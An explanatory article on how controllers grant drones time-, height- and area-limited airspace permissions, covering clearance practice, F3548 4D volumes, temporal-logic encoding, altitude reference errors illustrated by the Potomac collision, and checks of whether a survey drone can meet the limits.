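# Conditional authorisation of autonomous aircraft in airspace shared with crewed flight

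## What does it mean to let an aircraft fly on conditions?

A conditional authorisation is permission to fly that holds only while the aircraft keeps to stated limits, such as a length of time, a maximum height or an area it must stay above. An air traffic controller can use one when unrestricted permission would bring a drone too close to other aircraft but refusal would waste airspace that nobody else needs. These authorisations have become more important because companies want to fly drones near airports and over towns, where airliners and helicopters also fly, and because software does much of the flying. Controllers have long attached limits to nearly every permission they give airline pilots, and pilots have long had the right, and sometimes the duty, to refuse one.

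### Airspace, controllers and separation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sorts airspace into seven classes, lettered A to G. Classes A to E are controlled airspace, where controllers provide a service to at least some flights. F and G are uncontrolled, and pilots there are responsible for keeping clear of one another. The choice of class depends on how dense and complex the traffic is, what kind of flying goes on, how much safety the area needs and what the public interest requires, according to the FAA's *Chapter 3. Airspace*. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which both regulates aviation in the United States and runs its air traffic control.)

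Whether a pilot needs permission depends on the airspace class and the flight rules. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot navigates by instruments and follows a flight plan. Under visual flight rules, the pilot looks out of the window and stays clear of cloud. According to *ATC Clearance*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, instrument flights need a controller's permission in classes A to E, while visual flights need it only in B, C and D. Class A bars visual flights.

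A controller's first priorities are to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is called separation, and to warn of imminent danger, according to the FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*. Controllers can separate two aircraft by height, by path, or by time or distance along the same path. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* gives the usual US minimum for aircraft at the same height on radar as 3 miles within 40 miles of the radar antenna and 5 miles further out.

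These minima protect only the aircraft the controller knows about. In good weather, even an airline crew on an instrument flight has to watch for other aircraft, because visual flights may be in the same area without the controller's knowledge. Small drones add to this problem. In its *Guidance for ATCOs*, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) warned its members that an unapproved drone will most probably not appear on their displays and that pilots are unlikely to see it in time to avoid it.

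### The limits in an ordinary clearance

A clearance is a controller's permission for one aircraft to proceed as stated in controlled airspace. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances*, the British version of the European rule, requires a clearance to contain the aircraft's identification, the point at which the permission ends, the route, the height or heights to fly, and any other necessary instructions, including the time at which the clearance expires.

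Suppose an airline files a plan to fly from Pittsburgh to Chicago at 36,000 ft. Other traffic is using that level, so the controller clears the flight to Chicago by a different route and at 32,000 ft. The crew reads the safety-related parts back over the radio, and the controller listens for mistakes. The clearance limits where and how high the aircraft can fly, and may also limit when. The FAA tells pilots that controllers frequently have to assign a height or route other than the one requested, and that added conditions mean other aircraft are involved.

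Some clearances resemble what a drone might receive. If a US controller uses the word "cruise", the pilot gets a block of airspace, from the lowest permitted instrument altitude up to a stated ceiling, and may level off anywhere inside it. Airlines can also agree on alternative routes in advance. An eight-character code, such as PITORDN1 for one route from Pittsburgh to Chicago, stands for a complete replacement route. A controller can then reroute a departing flight in a few words when weather or congestion closes the original. This works only if both sides have the same current list of codes, which the FAA updates every 56 days.

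The FAA makes pilots responsible for accepting or refusing a clearance, and for requesting an amended one if the original would break a rule or, in their opinion, put the aircraft in jeopardy. The British rule likewise requires pilots to tell the controller when a clearance is not satisfactory, and the controller then amends it if practicable. The standard word for refusing is "unable". Controllers also use it when traffic rules out a pilot's request, and they offer another route or height where circumstances warrant it. These exchanges are very short and usually don't include reasons. The FAA advises pilots that controllers cannot spare time to explain, and that anyone who wants an explanation can write or telephone afterwards.

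US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*) require a pilot who has a clearance to follow it unless they obtain an amended one, face an emergency, or are responding to an alert from the on-board collision-avoidance system. A pilot who deviates for either of the last two reasons must tell the controller as soon as possible.

This arrangement works because the controller knows the traffic but not the aircraft's weight, engine condition or remaining fuel, while the pilot knows these but has only a partial picture of the traffic. The FAA describes the overlap between their duties as intentional, since either one may catch what the other misses. A pilot who replies "unable" to an instruction is therefore helping to keep the flight safe.

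### Land and hold short

A clear example of conditional permission in crewed flight is the land-and-hold-short operation, used at some airports where runways cross. The controller clears an aircraft to land on condition that it stops before the crossing runway, a taxiway or another marked point, so that other traffic can use the area beyond. Under the FAA's *Section 3. Airport Operations*, the pilot in command has final authority to accept or decline the clearance. Pilots may accept only after determining that they can land and stop within the available landing distance, which is published for each runway. They should decline if accepting would compromise safety, and tell the controller promptly, ideally before the clearance is offered.

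Controllers may offer a land-and-hold-short clearance only to some aircraft and only in some conditions. The current order, the FAA's *Land and Hold Short Operations (LAHSO)* (2025), requires a dry runway and at least 2,500 ft (about 760 m) of available landing distance. Any tailwind must be below 3 knots, and controllers must stop the operation if anyone reports low-level wind shear. The order excludes student pilots and experimental aircraft. It also groups aircraft types by the landing distance they need, adjusted for airport elevation, and excludes any type with no group number. The lightest group needs 2,500 ft at sea level and 2,850 ft at airports 7,000 ft up or higher. Group 8 needs 7,000 ft and 7,700 ft respectively.

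So there are two checks between the offer and the landing. The controller compares the aircraft type with a table, and the pilot then judges this particular aircraft on this runway in today's wind. The pilot can account for things the table leaves out, such as worn brakes or never having made such a landing before. The FAA warns that pilots may not be able to accept the offer once they are below 1,000 ft, and wants them to hear of it with ample time to prepare.

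A pilot who accepts the clearance must read it back in full, including the words "hold short of" and the place, and must then keep to it unless the controller amends it or an emergency occurs. The pilot may still abort the landing and climb away. The FAA reports that on several occasions the pilot working the radio accepted the condition and then forgot to tell the pilot who was flying. An uncrewed aircraft can fail the same way if one program accepts the limits and another steers.

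The term "conditional clearance" has a narrower meaning in radio procedure and is easily confused with conditional authorisation. SKYbrary's *Conditional Clearance* describes it as a clearance that takes effect only after a stated event, typically the passing of another aircraft. ICAO requires the identification, condition, clearance and a repeat of the condition, in that order, and gives the example "SAS 941, behind DC9 on short final, line up behind". Unlike the limits in a conditional authorisation, which determine when permission ends, the condition in a clearance determines when it starts.

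The narrow form has its own hazards, mostly mistaken identity. On an active runway, both pilot and controller must be able to see the aircraft that the condition refers to. In Dubai on 29 January 2024, a business jet's crew received a conditional clearance to cross a runway, mistook another aircraft for the one they had to wait for, and crossed while an Airbus A330 was taking off. The Airbus left the ground 1,330 m before the crossing point. The controller had used non-standard wording and switched the stop lights incorrectly, and the crew had not asked for clarification.

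### Aircraft with no pilot on board

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board but may well have one on the ground. British law defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for safely conducting the flight, either by working the controls or, when the aircraft flies automatically, by monitoring it and remaining able to change its course at any time. The definition appears in *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation summary from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A remote pilot may therefore supervise an entire flight without steering the aircraft.

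The same body of law calls a flight autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, and automated if the drone follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot still can. A drone that loses its radio link and flies home on a stored routine does not count as autonomous, and neither does one that plans and flies a whole survey by itself while someone who can call it back watches. Engineers use "autonomous" more loosely, for any aircraft whose software chooses its own course of action, so a drone that a research paper calls autonomous may be only automated in law.

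The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, an international group of regulators, has a finer scale. Its six levels run from manual operation (level 0) to full automation (level 5) and apply to each function separately. At level 3 the machine carries out the function while a human monitors it. At level 4 the human need not monitor it, but steps in after an alert. A drone can therefore be at level 3 for steering and level 4 for accepting or refusing a set of limits. The Law Commission found the scale clear but hard to turn into legislation, because the law has to decide whether the aircraft as a whole is remotely piloted or autonomous.

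The Law Commission concluded in its final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), that the existing rules for drones are fit for purpose on the whole, but that some areas need clarification or supplementary rules. According to its project page, *Aviation autonomy*, its recommendations include reallocating the pilot's responsibilities in fully autonomous operations and changing legislation so that traffic management services for drones can operate. The Government has yet to decide on them.

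Drone traffic management, called UTM in the United States and U-space in Europe, is a set of largely automated services that plan and coordinate drone flights. Approved companies, known as service suppliers, provide the services and handle flight requests. In the American version, described in the FAA's *Section 4. Airspace Access for UAS*, operators share their intended flights over a data network and resolve conflicts among themselves. No controller separates the drones, and operators are responsible for staying within the airspace constraints that the FAA publishes. The routine of offer, read-back and "unable" has relied on voice radio, which is no longer the main channel.

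### Three permissions that go by similar names

An operational authorisation is a regulator's standing approval for an operator to carry out a type of drone operation. British and European rules are stricter for riskier flights. Low-risk flights of drones under 25 kg, within the remote pilot's sight, fall into an "open" category and need no such approval. Flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the "specific" or "certified" categories, and operators in the specific category generally need an operational authorisation. American operators obtain comparable approvals through waivers and certificates, some of which limit the area and height of flights. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue a general US rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the final rule went to government review on 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

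An airspace authorisation is narrower. It permits one drone flight to use a stated piece of controlled airspace at a stated time. In uncontrolled airspace, small American drones within the pilot's sight can generally fly up to 400 ft (about 120 m) without one. Near an airport, the operator has to request one. The FAA's *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes maps that show the greatest height the FAA can approve in each area without further consulting the local control facility. The FAA's *Section 9. Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability* explains that the American request system works at the planning stage, before takeoff.

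A controller gives a clearance to a particular aircraft, can change it from one minute to the next as the flight proceeds, and uses it to keep that aircraft apart from others.

The names are easy to confuse. The FAA defines a clearance as "an authorization", and one of its standing approvals for drone operators is called a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization. Holding one permission does not grant the others. A survey company may have a regulator's approval to fly beyond sight anywhere in the country and still have no right to enter the airspace around a particular airport on Tuesday morning. If it then gets an airspace authorisation for Tuesday, a controller usually still won't watch the drone and steer other traffic around it. All three permissions can contain limits, and the drone has to satisfy every limit that applies.

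### When software has to answer

In a crewed aircraft, a refusal comes from a person who can feel the aircraft and see the runway. With a drone, software may answer "unable". A remote pilot could answer instead, but one person may be supervising many aircraft, and each new set of limits would then compete for that person's attention. The trade outlet Unmanned Airspace reported in *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* that the Law Commission saw no sense in fixing a maximum number of drones per remote pilot.

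Software can accept limits that the drone cannot keep, which leaves the controller relying on limits that the drone will break in flight. It can also refuse limits that the drone could have met, so the operator loses a flight and the controller loses some time. Accepting everything is more dangerous, because it removes the independent check that a pilot's refusal provides. A data link makes it easy to build such a system by accident, because an automatic acknowledgement can confirm that a message arrived when nothing on the drone's side has worked out whether the aircraft can comply.

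For example, a survey drone may need to photograph land inside an airport's controlled airspace. Its software requests 15 minutes, at heights up to 120 m, over a square of 600 m by 600 m. The controller offers 12 minutes, a ceiling of 60 m and half the square. In the terms above, this is a counter-offer to a request for an airspace authorisation, not a conditional clearance in the radio sense, because no other aircraft has to pass first.

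The offer covers a quarter of the airspace the operator requested, for four-fifths of the time. The whole square is small by a controller's standards, because the 3-mile minimum radar separation is at least eight times its width. Limits on the block therefore have to provide much of the protection that distance provides between airliners.

Even the controller's part in the example is open to dispute. IFATCA's 2019 guidance says that a controller handling live traffic should not also approve low-level drone flights, because the requests distract from the main job. The federation reported that this was already happening in several countries. It added that without clear procedures, one controller may approve what another rejects, depending on personal knowledge and experience.

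Like a pilot, the drone's side can accept the limits, answer "unable", or propose something else, such as the same half-square at 60 m for the full 15 minutes. A lower ceiling narrows the strip of ground the camera covers on each pass, so covering half the area can take more than half the flying. Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on the drone's speed, camera and battery, and on whether anything on the site is taller than 60 m.

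## How are limits of time, height and area written so that a machine can act on them?

A controller could offer a pilot a survey in a few words, such as "12 minutes, not above 60 m, western half only." The pilot fills in what those words leave out, such as when the 12 minutes begin and whether the 60 m is measured from the field or from sea level. Software cannot do that dependably, so whoever writes the limits must express each one as a number with a unit and a reference point.

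### Blocks of airspace with a start and an end

Service suppliers write most limits as 4D volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a boundary, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. The boundary is either a list of corners in latitude and longitude, which software joins into a polygon, or a centre point and a radius. The floor and ceiling are each given as a number, a unit and a reference surface. The start and end times are timestamps that include the date.

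The survey operator might request a block with four corners 600 m apart, a floor at ground level, a ceiling of 120 m, a start time of 10:00 and an end time of 10:15. The controller might then offer a block with two corners moved, the ceiling lowered to 60 m and the end time changed to 10:12. Software can compare the two blocks field by field.

If an authorisation ends at 10:12, a drone that takes off at 10:03 has nine minutes left, whereas "12 minutes" doesn't specify when the count starts. People often prefer durations, however. *Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a NASA field test in California in which drone operators entered a location, a minimum and maximum altitude, a start time and a duration. The software then checked each flight against an end time and flagged any drone that was outside its block or still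 flying after the block expired.

Over 11 runs with live drones, the operators built 40 volumes for flights. Researchers also had them deliberately submit faulty volumes. The software detected 19 that overlapped another flight and 20 that crossed the edge of the permitted area, and each time returned a message that a new plan was needed. This is good evidence that software can catch a badly placed volume, but the test staff had prepared the mistakes, and finding overlaps is the easy part. A human approver checked whether each volume suited the planned flight and gave the go-ahead by voice.

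### From blocks to a planned flight

Service suppliers can exchange these blocks using the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, from the standards body ASTM International. In F3548, a planned flight is called an "operational intent" and consists of one or more 4D volumes that touch or overlap. Each volume starts at the earliest time the drone could enter it and ends at the latest time the drone could leave.

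A survey usually needs a single volume over the site, because the operator only promises to stay inside it. A delivery flight needs a chain of volumes along its route. If a drone flies 2 km at 10 m/s and may leave up to 15 seconds early or late, one block around the entire route must stay reserved for 230 seconds. Four blocks of 500 m need only 80 seconds each, which reserves about a third as much airspace, measured as length multiplied by time. Shorter blocks give suppliers more geometry to compute, so ASTM caps the total number of corners in one flight's volumes. A flight can also combine the two, with a chain out to the site, one large block over it and a chain home.

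The blocks have to be larger than the planned path, because no drone follows a path exactly. ASTM suggests adding up three errors: in how the path is defined, in how the drone follows it, and in the drone's measured position. The vertical margin also has to allow for altitude sensor error and uncertainty about the height of the ground, and the time margin for wind and late departures. The blocks are sized to keep the drone inside them for at least a specified percentage of its flight time.

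An operator requesting a block adds this margin around the planned flight area, but when a controller sets the block, the operator has to fit the margin inside it. If the survey drone can stray by 10 m, its flight lines must stay 10 m inside the edges of the 600 m by 300 m half-square, which reduces the usable area by about a tenth.

When suppliers exchange finished blocks, only the supplier that draws a block has to know how well the drone flies. If they exchanged routes instead, each would need an accurate model of every operator's aircraft.

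### What F3548 can and cannot express

Under F3548, two flights conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point with a volume from the other while their time ranges overlap. Lower-priority flights must plan around higher-priority ones. Where the regulator does not allow conflicts between flights of equal priority, the flight planned first has precedence. This edition sets no requirements for fair access and only requires suppliers to log data that could inform future requirements.

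F3548 uses the same blocks for constraints, which are volumes that an authorised body publishes to restrict flying or simply to inform operators. Suppliers must tell operators about constraints, but operators are responsible for complying with them. In the test scenario of *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025), a single new constraint affects all 40 planned flights of two suppliers, at the same time as a drone already in the air has to replan because it can no longer stay within its volumes.

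Every planned flight has one of five states:

| State | Meaning | Volumes that other suppliers see |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan against nearby flights and constraints | The planned volumes |
| Activated | The operator has started to use the plan | The planned volumes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or tried to start early or late, but may recover | The planned volumes plus extra ones where the drone is likely to go |
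| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to the plan | Only volumes where the drone may go |
| Ended | The operator has finished with the airspace | None |

ASTM calls the extra blocks "off-nominal" volumes. They may overlap other flights, since they warn others where the drone could be. After a brief excursion, one small block may be enough. If the operator has lost control completely, the supplier may have to mark everything within the drone's remaining range. A nonconforming drone can return to the Activated state once it is back inside an agreed plan, but a contingent drone can only move to Ended.

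F3548 covers detecting conflicts but leaves suppliers to resolve them. It does not cover permission to enter airspace, so it has no message for a controller's "yes, but only until 10:12". The controller has to send that offer through a separate system, such as the American request service or the flight authorisation service in Europe's U-space, and the operator can then file a new plan with smaller volumes.

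ASTM estimates that separating planned flights in this way cuts the probability of a mid-air collision by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The estimate applies to drones that take part in the system, and depends on how many take part and how often they stray from their plans. It does not cover a passing helicopter unless someone has published a constraint around the helicopter's flight.

### How small the blocks can be

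Oversized blocks of airspace keep other flights out unnecessarily. *One-Shot Strategically Deconflicted Route and Operational Volume Generation for Urban Air Mobility* (Thompson, Xu and Wei, 2023) simulates flights and draws the blocks around the spread of positions. The later *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (Vitale, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the spread directly, then searches for the smallest set of blocks that contains it.

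Their method starts from a list of waypoints, each with a position and a velocity. A planning program works out the forces that take the drone from one waypoint to the next, within limits on force and speed. The model then moves the drone forward one second at a time:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + n(k)

Here x(k) is the drone's position and velocity at second k, u(k) is the planned force, and A and B describe how motion, drag and force change the state. The last term, n(k), is a random disturbance representing wind and model errors. Vitale and colleagues assume that it follows a bell curve and that each second's disturbance is independent of the others. The predicted position then follows a bell curve centred on the planned path, and its spread can be calculated exactly from the accumulated disturbances.

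For each second, the program draws a circle that contains the drone with at least 95% probability. The circle's radius is √(5.99·λ), where λ is the variance of the drone's position in the horizontal direction where it is most uncertain. An optimiser then looks for the set of rectangles that covers every circle with the smallest total of area multiplied by time. Each rectangle must last at least 60 seconds and overlap the next by at least 20 seconds, and may be aligned with the map's axes or rotated 45 degrees.

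Vitale and colleagues tested this in simulation on two flights of about 2 km, comparing it with a simple rule that cuts the flight into equal periods and reserves a fixed 300 m around the predicted path. The optimised blocks reserved 17.3% less airspace for a transit flight and 25.1% less for a circular monitoring flight with stops to hover. They also simulated one leg of the transit flight 10,000 times. About 5% of the paths fell outside the circles, as intended, and about 0.08% went beyond the reserved block.

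The savings depend on the 300 m rule, and a tighter rule would reduce them. They also exclude the extra safety buffer that U-space regulations add to each block. The 0.08% is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulated disturbances came from the same bell curve used to size the blocks. Real gusts last several seconds and are stronger around buildings, so a real drone could stray more often. Trials in measured wind would be a fairer test.

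The method does not reduce the height reserved, because every block reaches up to the U-space ceiling. It could not apply the survey drone's 60 m limit, which may be the limit that matters most to the controller if helicopters cross above the site.

### Before, throughout, by a deadline, afterwards

Limits apply at different times, which a list can hide. Some conditions must be true before the aircraft enters the airspace, some for as long as it is there, some by a deadline, and some after it has left.

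| When it applies | Crewed flight | Survey drone |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | The runway is dry before a land-and-hold-short clearance | The operator has received permission |
| Throughout | The aircraft keeps to its assigned height | The drone stays over the approved half and below 60 m |
| By a deadline | The aircraft departs before its clearance expires | The drone is out by 10:12 |
| Afterwards | The aircraft holds short until cleared to cross | The drone stays out unless it gets new permission |

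Engineers can write such conditions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, review its use for autonomous systems. The basic operators are "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until", and some versions attach time limits to them. If the clock starts at 10:00 and counts in minutes, the controller's offer becomes:

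□[0,12] ( F → (A ∧ h ≤ 60) ) ∧ □(12,∞) ¬F

F means that the drone is flying in the airport's controlled airspace, A means that it is over the approved half of the site, and h is its height in metres. The formula means that during the first 12 minutes, whenever the drone is flying in the controlled airspace, it must be over the approved half and no higher than 60 m. After that, it must not fly in the controlled airspace. The second half of the formula covers both the deadline and the period afterwards.

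A drone that never takes off satisfies this formula, so the operator's aim needs another term, ◇[0,12] Done, which means the drone finishes the photographs at some point within the 12 minutes. Computer scientists call the controller's part a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) and the operator's part a liveness property (something good eventually happens). The feasibility check must confirm that the drone can satisfy both.

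The condition before entry is written with the operator "until", as in "the drone does not fly in the airspace until it has permission". The standard operator also requires that permission eventually comes, so a drone that waited all day for permission and never received it would count as having broken the rule. Engineers avoid this with a weaker version of "until" that allows an endless wait. It is easy to use the standard version by mistake, and a person reading the English sentence would not notice the error.

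This kind of logic cannot express some conditions, such as the requirement that the drone always be able to leave the airspace in time. This condition concerns the flights the drone could make, not only the one it does make. Sogokon and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must always be able to reach a certain room, and write it in a different logic whose operators range over possible futures.

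A 4D volume can hold limits of place and clock time, but it has no field for an event. If the controller wants the drone to wait until a helicopter has left, someone has to watch the helicopter and then send a start time. Under the formula, one second at 61 m violates a 60 m ceiling, whereas ASTM's volumes allow a drone to be outside for a small share of its flight. An operator who accepts a 60 m ceiling needs to know which rule the controller means.

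Translating existing rules is harder than writing new ones. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and colleagues to put part of the Rules of the Air into temporal logic. The team formalised three short passages of the roughly 15,000-word rules. One bans taxiing without permission. Another requires aircraft "in the vicinity of an aerodrome" to turn left unless told otherwise, and software cannot apply this rule until "vicinity" is defined as a distance.

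### Height above what?

The h in the formula also needs a definition. In drone rules, height is usually measured from the ground. Charts for crewed aircraft mostly use height above mean sea level. Satellite navigation gives height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's shape. The messages that suppliers exchange under F3548 use the WGS-84 ellipsoid. Crewed aircraft mostly rely on barometric altimeters, which measure air pressure and convert it to height.

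The ground, sea level and the ellipsoid can be far apart. Suppose the survey site is 80 m above sea level, in a region where sea level is 47 m above the ellipsoid. A ceiling of 60 m above the ground is then 140 m above sea level and 187 m above the ellipsoid. If one program sends 140 and another reads it as a height above the ellipsoid, the drone's ceiling drops to 13 m above the ground, and the software will probably refuse a flight that the real ceiling allows. Around Washington, sea level is roughly 30 m below the ellipsoid, so the same mistake would allow the drone to fly 30 m too high.

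A single block has a flat ceiling, which causes another problem over uneven ground. Over a site with a 25 m hill, a ceiling 60 m above the lowest ground leaves only 35 m above the hilltop. The controller can accept the reduced height, raise the ceiling, or split the site into several blocks.

Air pressure changes with the weather, so pilots set their altimeters to a local value that controllers give them. Near sea level, an error of 10 hectopascals in that setting shifts the reading by about 80 m, more than the full height of the survey drone's block. A barometric altimeter has other errors even when the setting is right.

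### The helicopter route near Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on a published route, Route 4, which had a ceiling of 200 ft (about 60 m) on that stretch. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter crew probably believed they were below the ceiling when they were above it.

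The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew's altimeter probably read about 100 ft lower than the true height. The helicopter's flight recorder showed a discrepancy of that size, as did tests on three other helicopters from the same battalion. The crew had read back the correct pressure setting about 15 minutes before the collision. The NTSB found no unusual wear inside the altimeter, although *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) calls it faulty. The NTSB attributed the error to tolerances that the design allows, which in mechanical altimeters can add up to more than 100 ft. Airflow around the helicopter and its rotor also disturbs the pressure reading, and external fuel tanks make this worse. The usual check before takeoff cannot reveal this disturbance, because the rotor is not yet turning.

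Army procedures barred crews from flying below 100 ft, which left a band only 100 ft high. Army and FAA standards allow pilots to deviate by up to 100 ft above or below their intended altitude, so a competent crew with a working altimeter could leave the band unknowingly. The NTSB analysed 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025 and found that 260 (49%) exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

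The altimeter was only one of several causes. The NTSB listed first the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also criticised unclear and inconsistent FAA guidance on what the route altitudes meant, which operators had misinterpreted. On the ceiling itself, it found that neither the FAA nor the Army had noticed that a 200 ft limit was incompatible with the errors of the altimeters crews used to keep to it.

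In August 2025, the Army told Black Hawk pilots about the extra error and instructed them to stay 50 ft below any maximum altitude in a clearance. The survey drone needs the same kind of margin inside the edges of its half-square. Its software has to subtract the drone's own vertical error from the 60 m ceiling, and whoever sets that ceiling has to allow for altimeter errors in the aircraft above. An error of 100 ft is about 30 m, half the height of the drone's block.

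### Conditions spoken over the radio

A spoken condition also failed in the Potomac collision. Shortly before the impact, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Like the conditional clearance that went wrong in Dubai, this instruction depended on the crew picking out the right aircraft.

The crew didn't hear the controller say earlier that the jet was "circling to" a different runway, because interference obscured the words, and a keyed microphone blocked the instruction to pass behind the jet. Through goggles at night, the crew saw the approaching airliners as points of light that they could hardly tell apart. Only 5–7% of the airport's northbound arrivals in the previous year had landed on the runway the jet was heading for. The NTSB concluded that the crew probably mistook the jet for one of the aircraft lined up for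 the main runway.

The controller had no sign that the instruction had been lost. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop a way to alert controllers and crews when radio transmissions block each other. The jet's pilots, on a separate frequency, could hear the controller but not the helicopter's replies, and what they heard may have reassured them that the helicopter would keep clear.

F3548 deals with lost messages by giving every planned flight and constraint a version number that changes with each update. Before a supplier can register a new plan, it must show that it holds the current version of every nearby flight and constraint. If it has missed an update, it can't register the plan until it obtains the current version.

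This protection depends on a working network. In one exercise during the NASA test, operators submitted their plans before the data link was running. The local software had no data on other flights and could not check for overlaps, so the operators had to describe their blocks to the approver by radio.

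## How does an autonomous aircraft check whether it can meet the conditions?

Once the controller's limits are expressed as numbers, the drone's software can calculate whether the planned flight would stay within them. This calculation, called a feasibility check, uses the route, the drone's performance, the battery charge and the wind forecast. It has to finish before the operator replies to the controller.

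The survey drone poses a problem small enough to solve by hand. It photographs the site along parallel lines, called legs, each 600 m long. It flies at 10 m/s and needs 10 seconds to turn from one leg to the next. Getting from the launch point to the first leg takes 60 seconds, including the climb, and the return takes another 60. The photographs have to overlap, so the spacing between legs is half the flying height. A survey of n legs therefore takes 60n seconds of photography, 10(n − 1) seconds of turning and 120 seconds of transit:

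T(n) = 70n + 110 seconds

### Does the route fit inside the block?

At 60 m the legs are 30 m apart, so ten of them cover the 300 m width of the half-square. The outermost legs run 15 m inside its sides, so a drone that can stray by 10 m stays within the block there. But a 600 m leg runs from boundary to boundary, and a drone that overshoots a turn leaves the block, so the software has to end each leg 10 m early. This shortens each leg by 2 seconds, which is too little to change how many legs fit into 12 minutes, so the calculations below use the full 600 m.

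The route includes the launch and any detours round obstacles, as well as the legs. The crew has to launch from inside the approved western half, or the drone breaks the area limit as it lifts off. Under the lower ceiling, a drone at 55 m may have to go round a 50 m mast that would not affect it at 120 m.

How far a drone strays depends on the wind. Thompson, Taye and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Evaluation for Flight Mission Feasibility of a Small Octocopter*, simulated an eight-rotor drone of about 11 kg along a planned route in wind, and set out several ways to judge the result. The strictest rejects the route if any simulated position lies too far from the line. Another averages a score over the whole flight. A statistical version takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the drone's distance from its line over a short period, and estimates the chance that the distance d exceeds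 a limit D:

P(d ≥ D) = 1 − Φ((D − μ)/σ)

If a drone's distance from its line follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, the chance that it strays more than 10 m is about 0.1%. A score averaged over the flight is a poor test of whether a drone can meet a controller's limits, because the drone could leave its block for several seconds of a ten-minute flight and still score well.

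Predictions of drift can also be far too pessimistic. Vitale and colleagues' method draws a circle around each predicted position, but it applies forces planned in advance and does not let the drone steer back to its line. With the disturbance they assume, a drone that starts a leg at a known position has a circle about 110 m in radius after 60 seconds. To keep that circle inside a 300 m block, the drone could fly legs only in the middle 80 m. A survey operator would do better to use the tracking error recorded on the drone's own past flights.

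### Can the drone finish in time?

The original request passes this test. At 120 m the legs are 60 m apart, so ten of them cover the whole square in 810 seconds, within the 900 requested. The controller's offer fails. It halves the width of the area, but it also halves the flight height, which halves the spacing between legs. The half-square therefore still needs ten legs and 810 seconds, and the offer allows only 720.

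Nine legs take 740 seconds, which is also too long. Eight take 670 seconds and cover 240 m of the 300 m width, leaving 50 seconds to spare. An operator who keeps a tenth of the 720 seconds in reserve has 648 seconds, enough for seven legs, which take 600 seconds and cover 210 m.

The drone must also stay below the ceiling by at least its height error. With a 5 m buffer, it flies at 55 m, the spacing between legs shrinks to 27.5 m, and seven legs cover a strip 192.5 m wide. That is 64% of the half-square, or about a third of the ground in the original request.

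A late start makes this worse. A drone that leaves at 10:03 has 540 seconds until the authorisation ends, or 486 after subtracting the margin. It can fly five legs in that time, covering 137.5 m.

### Is there enough energy?

The drone can fly for 25 minutes on a full battery. The operator wants to land with 30% left, which leaves 1,050 seconds for the task and the flight home. The ten-leg plan needs only 810 seconds, so time limits the plan more than the battery does. The battery would rule out ten legs only if endurance fell to about 19 minutes, and seven legs only if it fell to about 14 minutes.

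A single endurance figure doesn't show that a drone uses different amounts of power to climb, hover and cruise. In *Safe to Fly?*, Taye, Coursey and colleagues split a delivery flight into such segments. Their software calculates the power for each segment from the aircraft's weight, rotor area and speed, and estimates how long the segment will last. It combines these into a power profile, converts the profile into electric current and predicts the battery's voltage for the rest of the flight. The flight counts as feasible if the predicted voltage never drops below 18 V.

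Voltage matters because a battery can still hold charge but supply too little voltage to keep a drone flying. Drawing current through the battery's internal resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the motors. With the 0.05 ohms that Taye and colleagues assume, the drop is 3 V at 60 amps and 5 V at 100 amps. A battery that would supply 22 V with no load therefore supplies 19 V at 60 amps, which is above the drone's minimum voltage, and 17 V at 100 amps, which is below it. This makes a hard climb near the end of a flight riskier than the remaining charge alone would indicate.

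Several teams have compared such predictions with real flights. *Quadcopter Mission Energy Prediction Using Machine Learning* (Healy and Nikolov, 2026) tests nine methods on a four-rotor drone, from textbook aerodynamics to detailed airflow simulation. The best was a linear regression, a weighted sum fitted to flight-test data, which predicted the energy for a representative mission to within 3% of the measured value. This is encouraging for operators, who can collect such data cheaply, but one mission is a narrow test.

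Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid DNN-Based Flight Power Estimation Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, predict before take-off how much power a small drone will use. A flight plan gives positions and speeds, but the drone also uses power on the constant small accelerations that keep it steady. Their software estimates those accelerations from earlier flights and feeds them to a neural network. The typical error in power was 6.12%, about 39% lower than that of a network given only the speeds.

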